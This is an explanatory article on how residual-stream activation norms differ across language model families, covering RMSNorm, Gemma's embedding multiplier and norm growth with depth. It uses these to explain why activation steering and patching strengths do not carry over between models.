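# Residual-stream scale across language model families and the transfer of steering and patching strengths

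## Residual streams, normalization and interventions

At each position in the text, a language model carries a vector, a long list of numbers, through a stack of layers. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and they edit it to find out what a model's internal states do or to change how the model behaves. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the stream, while activation patching overwrites the stream with values from a different run. The size of the edit matters in both methods. The typical length of residual-stream vectors differs by factors of thousands between model families, so an addition large enough to change one model's answers can have no effect on a second model and make a third produce gibberish.

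### The stream as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries. The model then passes it through its layers. Each layer has two branches: an attention branch, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. The output of a branch does not replace the vector. The model adds it:

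h(l+1) = h(l) + f(Norm(h(l)))

Here h(l) is the vector at one token position before step l, f is the branch, and Norm is a normalization that rescales the branch's input. A full layer takes this step twice, once for attention and once for the MLP, so h is always the embedding plus everything the branches have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it and write to it, and whatever one layer writes stays in the sum until a later layer writes something that cancels it. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and converts it into a score for every possible next token.

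The activation norm is the Euclidean length of h at a given layer and token:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

where d is the number of entries. (The vocabulary is unlucky here. A norm is a length, while Norm in the equation above is an operation on a vector.)

Elhage and colleagues left normalization out of their account for simplicity, noting that a model's other weights can absorb it "up to a variable scaling". That variable scaling is the main consideration in deciding how large an edit should be.

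### RMSNorm and scale invariance

The usual normalization in open models is RMSNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper form of LayerNorm, an older method that subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. It divides by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared entry, and then multiplies each dimension by a learned gain g:

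RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x)

Suppose the input vector is (1, 5, 7) and all the gains are 1. The squares are 1, 25 and 49, their average is 25, and the root mean square is 5. Dividing by 5 gives the output (0.2, 1, 1.4). Doubling the input to (2, 10, 14) also doubles the root mean square, to 10, so the output is unchanged.

The same thing happens with any positive factor s, because RMS(sx) = s · RMS(x) and the factor cancels. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives the identity for LayerNorm too. RMS(x) is the length of x divided by √d, so RMSNorm keeps each vector's direction and sets its length to √d before applying the gains. In real implementations the cancellation is not quite exact, because they add a small constant under the square root to prevent division by zero. The code in *Activation-Space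 Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) sets this constant to one millionth by default, which is negligible compared with the 25 in the example and would matter only for vectors close to zero.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, describe the branches as "blind to the norm of the residual stream". The length of the stream still affects how much each branch's output changes it. Suppose that a branch produces an output of length 2. If the stream has length 10, the output is a fifth as long as the stream. If the stream has length 20 and the same direction, the branch receives the same input and produces the same output, which is now only a tenth as long as the stream. Doubling the stream in the middle of a network therefore halves the relative weight of the next contribution. Overall length becomes completely irrelevant only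 at the very end, where dividing the last layer's vector by any positive number does not change the result of the final normalization (*GeoNorm*, 2026).

### Where models place the normalization

Model families differ in where they normalize, and the names for the options are easy to confuse.

| Placement | One step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the addition | Norm(h + f(h)) | The original 2017 transformer |
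| Before the branch | h + f(Norm(h)) | Llama 3 |
| On the branch output | h + Norm(f(h)) | OLMo 2 |
| Before the branch and on its output | h + Norm(f(Norm(h))) | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, call the first arrangement Post-LN, the second Pre-LN and the last Peri-LN. Post-LN resets the length of the stream itself at every step, and large language models have mostly abandoned it. Post-branch normalization, the extra step in Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, instead rescales only the new contribution before the model adds it. A Llama branch can write a vector of any length, but this extra step fixes the length of each contribution, up to its learned gains, however large the branch's raw output was.

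Sources disagree about where OLMo 2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, applies normalization. Kim and colleagues and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) both list it among the models that normalize the inputs and the outputs of each branch. The model's own technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), compares the old formula with the new one, which normalizes the outputs "instead of the inputs". The developers' formula is the better authority, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) partly supports it. That paper split the output of attention into the shares of its individual components. In an OLMo model, the shares added up to 3.05 times the true total without the output normalization in the calculation, and 0.9999 times with it. Llama 3.1 needed no such correction. This confirms that the OLMo model normalizes the output,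 but doesn't rule out that it also normalizes the input.

This detail limits the scale invariance described above. In Llama and Gemma, the branch receives a normalized vector, so the length of h cannot affect its output, but in OLMo 2 the branch receives h at its full length. Because an MLP is nonlinear, doubling the length of its input can change the direction of its output. Normalizing after the MLP sets the output's length but does not restore its direction.

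### Steering by addition

Steering changes the stream at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h ← h + αv

The vector v is the steering vector and the number α is the raw coefficient. The most common recipe for v is the difference of means. The researcher collects one set of prompts that show some property and another set that do not, runs the model on both, records h at the chosen layer, averages within each set, and subtracts:

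v = μ₊ − μ₋

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) illustrates this with "code safety", where the two sets are safe and malicious prompts. In three dimensions, if the first set's average is (6, 3, 2) and the second's is (2, 3, 4), then v is (4, 0, −2). An early version of the method from 2023 took the difference from a single pair of prompts. Later work averaged over many, which reduces the influence of any one prompt's wording.

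Published coefficients follow at least two conventions. Under one, v keeps its natural length, so α = 1 moves the activation by the full distance between the two averages, and the addition has length |α| · ‖v‖. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use another in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. They first divide v by its own length, so the addition has length |α|. A coefficient of 5 can therefore be a large change under one convention and a modest one under the other, even in the same model. Studies also differ in where they apply the vector. Lim and colleagues estimate their directions at the last prompt token but add them at every token position, whereas *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, adds its vectors only at the last prompt token.

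A steering coefficient must be large enough to produce the intended behaviour but small enough to keep the output coherent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived how token probabilities change with the coefficient α in a heavily simplified model, which has freely chosen context vectors and a single linear map to the next-token scores. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then declines. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than tokens that belong to it, which leaves a range of coefficients where the concept is prominent and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The value of α at which a token peaks also varies with the context. Their experiments on eleven language models support the main predictions, but the simplified model has no stack of layers, so the analysis does not cover what happens to the steering vector as it passes through successive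 layers.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that after αv is added to the stream, every later branch receives a different input and adds something different from before, because of the nonlinear functions in the MLPs and normalization itself. A later activation therefore does not equal its old value plus αv, even though the stream is a sum. Patrawala and colleagues measured a case of this by taking the vector that one layer had contributed to the stream and adding a further multiple of it. As the multiple grew, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against the addition, in a nearly linear relationship. They found partial cancellation between neighbouring layers in five of the seven model families they studied. They suggest that this may be one reason why steering often takes such large coefficients, but they did not test that.

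### Activation patching

Patching is a causal test of whether a particular activation carries the information that produces the answer. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts, for instance "The currency of Japan is" and "The currency of Mexico is", and saves the activations from the second run. The experimenter then reruns the first prompt, replacing h at one layer and one token position, say the position of "Japan", with the saved h from the position of "Mexico". If the model now answers "peso", the replaced activation was enough to determine which country's currency the model gave. If it still answers "yen", the model either gets the information from elsewhere or has already copied it to a later position. Researchers can repeat the test across layers and positions to map where the model holds the information.

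Replacing h_A with h_B is the same as adding the difference h_B − h_A with a coefficient of 1. Patching therefore has no explicit coefficient, and the donor run determines both the direction and the length of the edit.

### The same vector in two models

An edit to the stream affects later branches through the normalizations that follow it, so its effect depends on its size relative to the stream. In the earlier example, h = (1, 5, 7) normalizes to (0.2, 1, 1.4). Adding v = (4, 0, −2) gives (5, 5, 5), which normalizes to (1, 1, 1), so the next branch receives a very different input. If the stream is a hundred times longer, (100, 500, 700), its normalized value is the same as before, but adding the same v gives (104, 500, 698), which normalizes to about (0.208, 1.001, 1.398). The branch's input barely changes. To reproduce the first result, v would also have to be a hundred times longer.

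For small additions the general rule, with the gains set to 1, is

RMSNorm(h + v) − RMSNorm(h) ≈ (√d / ‖h‖) · v⊥

where v⊥ is the part of v at right angles to h. (The part along h only stretches or shrinks the stream, and normalization removes it.) The length of the existing activation sits in the denominator. The OLMo 2 developers ran into the same relation during training: when their embeddings became very small, the normalization became very sensitive to changes in them, and the early layers produced large gradients.

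Activation norms in real models can differ by far more than a factor of a hundred. Lim and colleagues measured them in the middle layers of several networks. They used the last token of the prompt, which avoids the first token, where a few extreme values called massive activations often dominate. The median norm was 8.01 at layer 13 of Llama 3.1 8B and 60,778.64 at layer 23 of Gemma 3 12B, about 7,600 times as large. Using the mean instead would change little, since it differed from the median by about 1 percent at the layers they selected.

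A steering vector of length 4 is half as long as a typical activation in that Llama layer, but about one fifteen-thousandth as long as one in the Gemma layer. A vector of length 30,000, about half as long as a typical Gemma activation, would be more than 3,700 times as long as a typical activation in the Llama layer. If it were added there, the sum would point almost exactly along the steering vector, and the next branch would receive practically the same input for every prompt.

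*Rule vs. Consequence* calls the absolute value of the coefficient α "not interpretable in isolation". It uses a coefficient of 60 in a Qwen model and 2 in a Llama model, after allowing for the size of the existing activations, and reports the same qualitative effects in both.

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) took a steering dose that worked in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and applied it to Gemma 3 4B without rescaling it. In Gemma, the dose was only 0.02 times the typical difference between the activations for the clinical categories being compared. It changed 13 of 1,624 generated answers, while a random vector changed 12. Someone who looked only at the average effect could have concluded that the direction has no influence on Gemma's answers, even though the experiment had barely disturbed the model.

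## Embedding scaling in Gemma and why raw coefficients share no unit

Google's Gemma models multiply every token embedding by the square root of the model's width before the first layer. In Gemma 3 12B, whose residual stream has 3,840 entries, that factor is about 62. Llama has no such factor, but this difference explains less of the 7,600-fold gap between the activation norms of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B than one might expect. Rescaling the whole model, rather than only its embeddings, is a simpler change that helps show why.

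### Rescaling a whole model

Take a model that normalizes before each branch, such as Llama 3.1, and choose a positive number k. Multiply the embeddings by k. Then multiply the output of every branch by k too, which only requires multiplying the last weight matrix of each attention branch and each MLP. Leave everything else as it was. If h′ stands for the rescaled model's stream, then h′(l) = k · h(l) at every step, and the model's next-token scores are the same as before. The proof goes one step at a time:

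1. At the start, h′(0) = k · h(0), because the embeddings are k times as long.
2. If h′(l) = k · h(l), the next branch receives Norm(k · h(l)) = Norm(h(l)), the same input as in the original model.
3. The branch therefore computes the same thing as before, and its enlarged last matrix turns the result into k · f(Norm(h(l))).
4. The sum is h′(l+1) = k · h(l) + k · f(Norm(h(l))) = k · h(l+1).
5. After the last layer, the final normalization removes k, so the next-token scores do not change.

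The small constant ε inside the normalization makes this slightly inexact. With x as the input vector and q as the average of its squared entries, the normalization returns x / √(q + ε). For the input kx it returns x / √(q + ε/k²), so the rescaled model behaves exactly like the original with ε/k² in place of ε. For a typical middle-layer activation in Llama 3.1 8B, q is about 0.016. If k were 1/100, the average squared entry would fall to about 1.6 millionths, and with an ε of one millionth the normalized vectors would be about 22 percent too short. For k above 1, the error is smaller than in the original model.

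In Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, post-branch normalization would cancel the enlargement of the last matrix, so the factor k has to be applied to the learned gains of that normalization instead. According to its developers, OLMo 2 passes h to its branches unnormalized, so the argument fails at step 2 for that model.

Model designers already use this freedom. *u-μP* (2024), which sets up networks so that their internal values start with a typical size of 1, proves a related result for pre-norm models. Scale can be divided differently between the branches and the skip connections around them, and the final stream changes only by a fixed factor.

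The factor can vary with depth. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) shows that for any positive numbers a(l) there is a network that computes the same function with a stream of a(l) · h(l) at layer l. That network needs an extra multiplication on the path around each branch, which ordinary pre-norm models don't have, so the result doesn't show how to rescale Llama's stream this way by editing its weights. Mazaheri checked the construction on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the stream from layer 20 upward. In 32-bit arithmetic, no next-token score moved by more than 0.000014. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many open models use, rounding errors accumulated and the same construction drifted by about 3 percent.

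The 32-bit test did change Mazaheri's estimate of how strongly a small addition at layer 19 moves the final stream. The estimate doubled exactly, although the model's predictions stayed the same. The raw distance by which a steering vector moves the last activation therefore also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

### A coefficient without a unit

Suppose that a coefficient α and a steering vector v work well in the original model, where the edited activation is h + αv. In the rescaled model the stream is k · h, so the same effect requires k · h + kαv, which is k(h + αv). Keeping the old coefficient gives k(h + (α/k)v), which has the same effect as a coefficient of α/k in the original. The two models produce the same text for every prompt, so the required coefficients differ only because of scale, and a raw coefficient can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of its model.

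Whether α needs adjusting depends on the convention for v. A difference of means computed inside the rescaled model is already k times as long, so the old α still works. If the researcher divides that vector by its own length, the factor is lost and α must be multiplied by k. Keeping the vector's natural length therefore accounts for a uniform rescaling, though real models differ by more than a uniform factor.

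In *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026) define a "neural unit", by analogy with units in physics, as the rule for how a quantity changes when someone rescales the model internally. Normalization removes the stream's unit, each branch restores it, and only quantities with the same unit can sensibly be added. This means αv must have the same unit as the stream, so "a coefficient of 5" is like a length of 5 without metres or feet specified. The researchers also built a transformer that fixes the unit by normalizing the stream after every addition. At 124 million parameters, its average loss was within 0.005 nats of an ordinary pre-norm model's (a nat is a unit of prediction error), so fixing the scale seems to do little harm at that size.

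*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that, in a layer without normalization, one can replace every activation h with Ah, for any invertible matrix A, without changing the outputs, as long as the next weight matrix absorbs the inverse of A. The steering vector v then becomes Av, which can differ from v in both direction and length. RMSNorm rules out most of these changes. With its learned gains moved into the next weight matrix, it only allows A to be a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform rescaling. These changes preserve the ratio ‖αv‖/‖h‖, which is a good reason to report it, although equal ratios aren't guaranteed to have equal effects in different models.

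Recent steering papers accept that raw coefficients share no unit. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) gives all its vectors within a layer the same length and still warns that the coefficient is not directly comparable across layers or models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids a fixed coefficient because the same value would be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another.

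*Deep Noir* (2026) multiplies its steering directions by an arbitrary constant of 450 and then by a second number, M, that a search fits to each model. Changing the constant by a factor of two shifted the best M by about the same factor and left accuracy unchanged. The best M was about 0.2 for Llama and OLMo models with roughly a billion parameters, and about 1.0 for Gemma. The size of the edit depends on the product of the constant and M, together with the length of the direction, so neither number is informative alone.

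### Multiplying only the embeddings

Gemma's multiplier is a different kind of change, because it applies to the embeddings and leaves the branches alone. If k multiplies only h(0), the first step becomes

h′(1) = k · h(0) + f(Norm(h(0)))

The first branch produces the same output as before, but that output is now added to a stream k times as long. The new stream is therefore not a multiple of the old one, and the second branch receives a different input. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) states that later blocks do not eliminate the change of scale. Removing the multiplier from a trained Gemma would therefore change what the model computes.

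The multiplier makes sense because Gemma uses the same table to look up input embeddings and to score possible next tokens, and the two uses need vectors of different lengths. A token's score is the dot product of its row in the table with the final normalized vector, which has a length of about √3,840 ≈ 62 when the gains are 1. If the row has length 1 and points in a random direction, its score is typically around 1 in size, which is a reasonable starting point for a probability distribution. If the row had length 62, typical scores would be around 62 in size. A gap of 62 between two tokens' scores makes one token about 10²⁷ times as likely as the other, so an untrained model would be extremely overconfident.

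Rows of length 1 are too short for the input side, however. A Hugging Face copy of Gemma code in JAX, a Google programming library, stores each normalization gain as an offset from 1 and starts the offset at zero, so each gain starts at 1. Post-branch normalization then gives every contribution in a model of width 3,840 a starting length of about 62. An embedding of length 1 would be about 1/62 as long as the first contribution added to it. Multiplying the embedding by √3,840 makes it as long as the contributions and keeps the table's rows short enough for scoring. The original 2017 transformer used the same multiplication, also with a shared table.

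The trained weights are broadly consistent with this picture. The documentation for Penzai, a library for inspecting neural networks, shows a few values from Gemma 2B. None of the embedding table entries shown exceeds 0.54 in absolute value, and the offsets shown for the final normalization correspond to gains between about 1.3 and 1.9. These gains have therefore not shrunk to compensate for long embedding rows. At Gemma 2B's width of 2,048, the multiplier is about 45, so an entry of 0.535 enters the residual stream as roughly 24.

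### The leverage of the first layers

The length of the embedding determines how far the first branches can turn the stream. When a branch writes a vector of length w at right angles to a stream of length ‖h‖, the stream turns by an angle of

θ = arctan(w / ‖h‖)

A write of length 6 turns an embedding of length 60 by 5.7 degrees, but it turns an embedding of length 1 by 80.5 degrees. A steering vector added at that point follows the same formula, so one of length 6 would change the longer embedding slightly and practically replace the shorter one.

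*Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* extends this to many layers. If S is the sum of the greatest lengths that the branches can write, and the embedding is longer than S, then the total angle in radians is at most

(π/2) · S / (‖h(0)‖ − S)

This bound limits the turn in the stream to 22.5 degrees when the embedding has length 60 and there are two writes of length at most 6 each. The bound is loose, since two such writes at right angles to the embedding and to each other would turn the stream by only about 8 degrees. The bound does not apply when the embedding has length 1.

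The paper also reports measurements from the text encoder of an image generator. A common way to teach such a generator a new object is to train an embedding for it, and these embeddings often end up with lengths above 20, while ordinary ones have lengths of about 0.4. Each block turned the overlong embeddings by 21.33 degrees on average. When the researchers held the length to an ordinary value and trained only the direction, the average was 33.52 degrees. The two sets of embeddings also differ in direction, so length may not account for the whole difference. The encoder's weights were also frozen, whereas Gemma trained with its multiplier from the beginning and could learn branches that write longer vectors.

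A small experiment in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) suggests that training can produce this kind of compensation. The task was to classify three-dimensional shapes regardless of their size. Attention blocks with normalized inputs and no residual stream easily learned to ignore size. In a full transformer, the residual stream carried the input's size past the normalization. After training, the attention outputs were longer than the residual-stream vectors they were added to, which reduced the influence of the input's size.

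### How much of Gemma's scale the multiplier explains

Gemma's multiplier would explain the most if it acted like the uniform k of the thought experiment, with every branch output growing in proportion. Even then, it would account for a factor of 62 in the 7,600-fold gap between Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaving a factor of about 120 unexplained.

That assumption is probably too generous. Lim and colleagues measured a length of about 60,779 at layer 23 of the Gemma model. For the embedding alone to account for that, its row in the table would need a length of about 980, or a typical entry of about 16. The entries that Penzai prints are all far smaller, though they come from a few rows of Gemma 2B, not the 12B model. If a row of the 12B table has length 1, the multiplied embedding has length 62, about 0.1 percent of the norm at layer 23, so nearly all the length there must come from the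 branches.

Post-branch normalization makes it possible to estimate how much the branches add to the residual stream. Each contribution has a length of at most 62 times the largest gain in its normalization. By layer 23, the model has added about 46 contributions. With gains of 1, their sum would have a length of at most about 2,850, even if they all pointed in the same direction. The largest gain must therefore exceed 20 to account for the stream's length at that layer. If the contributions were all at right angles to one another, the gains would need to be around 145.

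Gains of this size are larger than needed to compensate for the multiplier, since a gain of about 1 is already enough to match an embedding of length 62. The multiplier sets the stream's starting length and somewhat favors branch outputs on that scale. The rest of the increase happens in the layers, and Gemma 2 27B shows the same growth with depth. Estimating the multiplier's effect more cleanly would require training the same architecture with and without it and comparing the activation norms.

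EmbeddingGemma is a small Gemma model that turns text into vectors for search. According to a copy of its model card on Hugging Face, its activations do not support float16, a number format that cannot represent values above 65,504. The model's width is 768, so its embedding multiplier is only about 28, and an entry in the embedding table would have to exceed 2,300 for the multiplication alone to cause an overflow. The large values must therefore arise later, though possibly inside a branch rather than in the residual stream.

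### Fixed multipliers in other families

Like Gemma, xAI's Grok-1 and Grok-2 multiply their embeddings by the square root of the model's width. Grok-1 has a width of 6,144, according to a configuration file on Hugging Face, and its default multiplier in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, is 78.3837. The Hugging Face configuration for Grok-2 gives a width of 8,192 and a multiplier of 90.5097. Both models also multiply their final scores by a fixed number below 1.

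IBM's Granite 3.0 and OpenBMB's MiniCPM multiply embeddings by a constant that does not depend on width. The configurations of Granite 3.0 8B and MiniCPM 2B both set it to 12. Both models also scale down each branch output before adding it to the residual stream. Granite's factor is 0.22, and MiniCPM's is 1.4 divided by the square root of its 40 layers, which is also about 0.22.

| Model | Width | Embedding multiplier | Branch factor | Ratio |
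|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,152 | 33.9 | 1 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3,840 | 62.0 | 1 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 73.3 | 1 | 73.3 |
| Grok-1 | 6,144 | 78.4 | 1 | 78.4 |
| Granite 3.0 8B | 4,096 | 12 | 0.22 | 54.5 |
| MiniCPM 2B | 2,304 | 12 | 0.22 | 54.2 |

The last column follows from the scale symmetry. Multiplying Granite's embeddings and branch outputs by 1/0.22 produces an equivalent model with an embedding multiplier of 54.5 and a branch factor of 1. By this measure, Granite amplifies its embeddings about as much as Gemma does, although the constant in its configuration is much smaller. The equivalent model would need steering additions about 4.5 times as long as the published model does. The ratio covers only the fixed constants, and the learned weights can increase or decrease the size of the embeddings relative to the branch outputs.

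Some models get a similar result without a constant multiplier. MuseGlimmer, which the vLLM documentation describes as a derivative of Gemma 2, applies RMSNorm without gains to the token embeddings. This gives every embedding the same length, the square root of the width, whereas Gemma's multiplier preserves the relative lengths of the rows in the embedding table.

### The multiplication in code

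vLLM's code for Gemma 3 multiplies the token embeddings by the square root of the model's width before passing them to the first layer. It then computes the next-token scores from the same embedding table without the multiplier. Google's documentation for Gemma's *gm.nn.Embedder* describes the same structure, a single module with one function for encoding tokens and another for decoding vectors into scores. In NVIDIA's *bridge.models.gemma.modules*, the multiplication depends on a configuration setting, so a wrong setting would change the model without raising an error.

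The constant is often a rounded version of the square root. Daniel and Michael Han (2024) point out in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* that Google's code converts it to the data type of the embeddings. In bfloat16, which has only about two to three significant digits, 55.4256 becomes 55.5 for Gemma 7B, and 45.2548 becomes 45.25 for Gemma 2B. The same rounding gives 62 instead of 61.97 for Gemma 3 12B, and 73.5 instead of 73.32 for Gemma 3 27B. These errors are at most about a quarter of a percent, too small to matter when choosing a steering strength, but they do matter when checking whether two implementations produce identical activations.

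The effect of an edit to Gemma's embeddings depends on where the code multiplies them. Researchers usually edit activations with a hook, a function that reads or changes the output of one part of the model as it runs. In Hugging Face's code for Gemma 3, a special embedding class does the multiplication, so a hook on its output receives the multiplied vectors. Ji's 2025 printout of Gemma 3 27B, in *Gemma explained*, shows this class by name. Ji's 2024 printout of Gemma 7B shows an ordinary embedding module instead, and a later line of code does the multiplication. A hook on that module receives the vectors before they are multiplied, so a steering vector of length 6 added there enters the first layer with a length of about 333.

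The same problem affects researchers who bypass the lookup and supply embeddings directly. vLLM's code for the first Gemma multiplies these embeddings too, but its code for Gemma 3 does not. Someone who passes already multiplied embeddings to the first Gemma applies the factor twice, which makes them about 3,000 times as long as the table rows in Gemma 7B. Someone who passes unmultiplied rows to Gemma 3 12B supplies embeddings that are 62 times too short. Experimenters who add noise to embeddings also need to check whether the code multiplies them afterwards. vLLM leaves Gemma 3's vision embeddings unmultiplied, so a typical length measured on text tokens may not hold for them.

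Hooks after a layer run when the embedding multiplier has already been applied. In vLLM, however, Gemma layers return two vectors, the latest MLP contribution and the stream without that contribution, and the next normalization adds them. Adding a steering vector to either one has the same effect on the sum, but measuring only the first vector gives the norm of the MLP contribution instead of the activation norm.

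TransformerLens, a library for studying model internals, applies Gemma's embedding multiplier when it loads the weights. The conversion code for its HookedTransformer class multiplies the input table by the square root of the width and leaves the output table unmultiplied. Its embedding hook therefore receives vectors at full scale, and its input matrix W_E does not match the table in the original files. In any library, users can check whether a hook comes before or after the multiplication by dividing the length of the vector at the hook by the length of the token's row in the original table. The ratio is close to 1 before the multiplication and close to the square root of the width after it.

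## Growth of activation norms with depth

In most language models, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, often by a roughly constant percentage per layer. A steering vector of fixed norm is therefore smaller relative to the residual stream in late layers than in early ones. The growth rate differs a lot between models. An early edit also changes the outputs of later layers, so the growth curve alone does not show which layer is best for an intervention.

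### Growth in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, two interpretability researchers who had independently noticed the growth published measurements for GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. They had GPT-4 write dozens of strings resembling GPT-2's training text, added a few of their own, and recorded the activation norm at every layer and token position. They excluded position 0 from their averages because the norm of the special token there rises sharply in the first layers and falls near the end. At the other positions, the norm grew almost exponentially from layer 5 to layer 41, by about 4.5 percent per layer.

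At that rate the norm doubles about every 16 layers, and over 48 layers it grows by a factor of 1.045⁴⁸ ≈ 8.3. A vector of length 10 is 10 percent as long as a stream of length 100. By the end the stream has a length of about 830, and the same vector is only 1.2 percent as long. Keeping it at 10 percent would take a raw coefficient about eight times as large. (This extends the rate of the middle layers to the whole network. The first few layers grow faster.)

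In most of the other open models tested, the norm grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models, but fell in the later layers of some EleutherAI models.

Exponential growth is puzzling because the branches receive normalized inputs, so a larger stream norm does not by itself make their outputs larger. But in GPT-2 XL the outputs of both branches grew along with the stream, though attention fell behind after about layer 30. The researchers considered two explanations. The later layers might have larger weights, or some property that survives normalization, such as the number of separate features in the stream, might make the branches' outputs larger.

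For attention, the product of the two matrices that determine what each head writes grew in size at about the same rate as the attention output. When the MLPs in every layer received random vectors of equal size, their outputs grew from layer 30 to layer 43 at the same rate as in normal operation. Since these inputs did not depend on the layer, the growth there must come from the weights.

The match was incomplete. On random inputs, the heads' summed output was five times as long as the real attention output. The MLP outputs were also too long, because random vectors switched on about four times as many hidden units as real activations did. No single MLP weight matrix grew at the expected rate, although the share of active hidden units rose exponentially between about layers 5 and 20. The evidence favors larger effective weights but does not fully explain how the MLPs produce the growth.

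The length of a contribution and its direction both matter. If a layer adds a vector w that is r times as long as the stream, at an angle θ to it, then

‖h + w‖² = ‖h‖² · (1 + 2r cos θ + r²)

To increase the residual stream's norm by 4.5 percent, a contribution needs a norm 4.5 percent as large as the stream's if it points along the stream, or about 30 percent as large if it is at right angles to it. The contributions in GPT-2 XL were too small to produce the growth at right angles, so they must have pointed partly along the existing stream.

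### Overshadowing and cancelling

The researchers favor the explanation that a model can overshadow old content more easily than it can cancel it. To remove a vector u from the stream, a layer has to write −u at the correct length, which it cannot determine from its normalized input. If each layer instead writes its new content a few percent longer than the last, the old content gradually shrinks relative to the rest of the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple version of the argument. The sum of L independent contributions of length 1 has a typical length of √L, so after 25 such contributions the next layer needs to write a vector of length 5 to have a chance of overwriting them.

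A commenter objected that the weight measurements show how the norm grows but are only loosely connected to the explanation about cancelling. The researchers agreed that they had evidence for how the norm grows but only a guess about why. One of them suggested that growth is a neat way to let old information fade, and that a few circuits could amplify whatever the model needs later. Another commenter proposed that a larger norm might let a layer choose among a larger number of nearly perpendicular directions. Giving the model more attention heads of smaller dimension could test this, but it would also change the model's loss, making the result hard to interpret.

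The researchers also corrected an argument about weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. They had reasoned that if the stream grows despite this penalty, the growth must be useful. They later added that training code often exempts the normalization gains from weight decay, in which case a model can enlarge its outputs without incurring the penalty.

There is also evidence that models cancel some content. Position 0 cannot receive information from any other position, so its activations are the same for every prompt and the model can learn exactly what to subtract, which would explain why the norm at that position falls again. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found signs of cancelling at ordinary positions too. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems and measured the angle between each layer's contribution and the stream.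 After the first few layers, contributions in the first half of the network mostly pointed against the stream, and around the middle they began to reinforce it. Cancelling is therefore possible without a fixed input, although these angles do not show how precisely a layer can remove a particular feature.

### Gemma 2 27B and other recent models

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured the activation norm on short stories after each of Gemma 2 27B's 46 layers, numbered 0 to 45. The average starts at the 50th token, which excludes position 0. The growth rates below are calculated from the reported norms.

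| Layers | Mean norm | Average change per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 940 to 3,300 | +11.0% |
| 12 to 31 | 3,300 to 19,400 | +9.8% |
| 31 to 42 | 19,400 to 29,200 | +3.8% |
| 42 to 43 | 29,200 to 25,100 | −14.0% |
| 43 to 45 | 25,100 to 42,900 | +30.7% |
| 0 to 45 | 940 to 42,900 | +8.9% |

The average growth rate is about twice that of GPT-2 XL, and it compounds to a factor of 46 instead of 8. A vector of length 940 would be as long as the stream after the first layer, 28 percent as long at layer 12, 4.8 percent at layer 31 and 2.2 percent at the end. A researcher who uses this vector length at every layer is therefore testing a very strong edit early on and a weak one later, and could easily mistake the difference in strength for a difference between layers.

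The drop in Gemma's activation norm after layer 42 must come from layer 43, which adds a vector that points partly against the stream and has a norm of at least about 4,100. Hollowell attributes the drop to Gemma's final normalization and its large gains, but that normalization acts only after the last layer, so it cannot shorten the stream at layer 43.

The emotion vectors in this study are differences of means, and their average length also grew almost steadily with depth. Keeping such vectors at their natural length therefore compensates for at least part of the growth in the residual stream's norm.

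Activation norms grow at very different rates in other current models. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) measured the norm of the average activation for each of a set of concepts. From the first layer to the last, it grew by a factor of 192 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 90 in a 4-billion-parameter one, but only 5 in Gemma 2 2B and 7 in Pythia 12B. Size did not predict growth within the Qwen family, so the paper treats growth as a property of the architecture.

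Architecture alone cannot explain how much norms grow, since Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 27B share a design but have growth factors of 5 and 46. Part of the gap comes from depth, because a factor of 5 over the smaller model's 26 layers is 6 to 7 percent per layer, fairly close to the larger model's 8.9 percent. The two studies also averaged differently. The growth factor also depends on the starting norm, which Gemma's embedding multiplier makes large, but Pythia's norms also grow little and it has no such multiplier.

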